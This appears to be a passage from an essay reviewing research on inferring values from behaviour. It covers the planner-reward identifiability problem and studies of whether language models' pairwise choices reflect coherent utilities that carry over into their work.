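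Behaviour depends on what someone wants and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second factor the *planner*. If *R* is the reward function and *p* the planner, we can observe only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. For example, a man who pays for a gym and never goes may want to be fit but lack willpower. He may instead want to support the gym and be acting sensibly, or he may want nothing and pay out of habit.

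Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't identify their values. A planner that does the same thing whatever the reward, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. So does a perfect planner that gets a reward for whatever it happens to do. The explanation most people would accept needs far more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number sways someone's offer for chocolate and their offer for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Someone who pursues a goal fairly well acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

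People nevertheless judge one another's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or an ordinary mistake. An observer has to start with such assumptions, because they can't be inferred from the behaviour alone.

This matters less if one only wants to know whether two learners would act alike. If they made the same choices in every situation, including those where they had great power, it would make no difference which was in charge. This matters when a researcher has seen only some of their choices, or wants to know what either would do with better judgement. For two retrained copies of a model, it may be reasonable to assume that both make the same kinds of mistakes, and so to attribute the remaining differences to values. That assumption is much harder to defend for a person and an AI.

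### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover what language models want by assuming that their choices reflect stable preferences plus noise. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

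Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is again the proportion of a bell curve below a given point.

The more capable a model was, the better these utilities predicted its choices. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of every pair of models by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. They suggest this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text.

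This is evidence that values are robust to many differences in training, at least on average over ordinary outcomes. It is weaker evidence about outcome loss, since the councillors' ratings correlated at 0.996 before anyone gave them a budget. The shape of the utilities also matters. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a single good, such as the number of lives saved in one country, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well. Such a curve flattens as the quantity grows. This would favour mixed outcomes over extreme ones if models added up the utilities of different goods, but the curves for single goods don't show whether they do.

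Some later work disputes that the fitted numbers are values at all. Khan and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared when it could decline to choose. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote better and worse versions of 100 of the original outcomes, seven versions of each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer a better version of it at least as often. They checked whether the rate at which a model chose the outcome ever fell as the outcome improved:

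| Model | Never fell, without reasoning | Never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 percent | 58.2 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 percent | 74.3 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 percent | 58.6 percent |

Coherence on this test didn't rise steadily with model size, and reasoning made a large difference. The test is strict, because a fall from 50 to 48 percent counts as a failure, so two models could fail it often and still have similar utilities overall. But a powerful optimiser would choose among improved versions of good outcomes, and these models' preferences among such outcomes were unreliable.

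Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the entry written for the outcome the model favoured 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling a model how important it was to do well raised the figure to 76.8 percent. A harmful cause lowered it to 40.5 percent compared with no cause, so consequences could affect the work.

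Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other settings. A model may still use its preferences when it has to pick an outcome, even if they don't affect how well it writes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models they studied named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A more direct way to test outcome loss would be to give two models the same budget in a simulated town, let each spend all of it, and have each rate both resulting towns.
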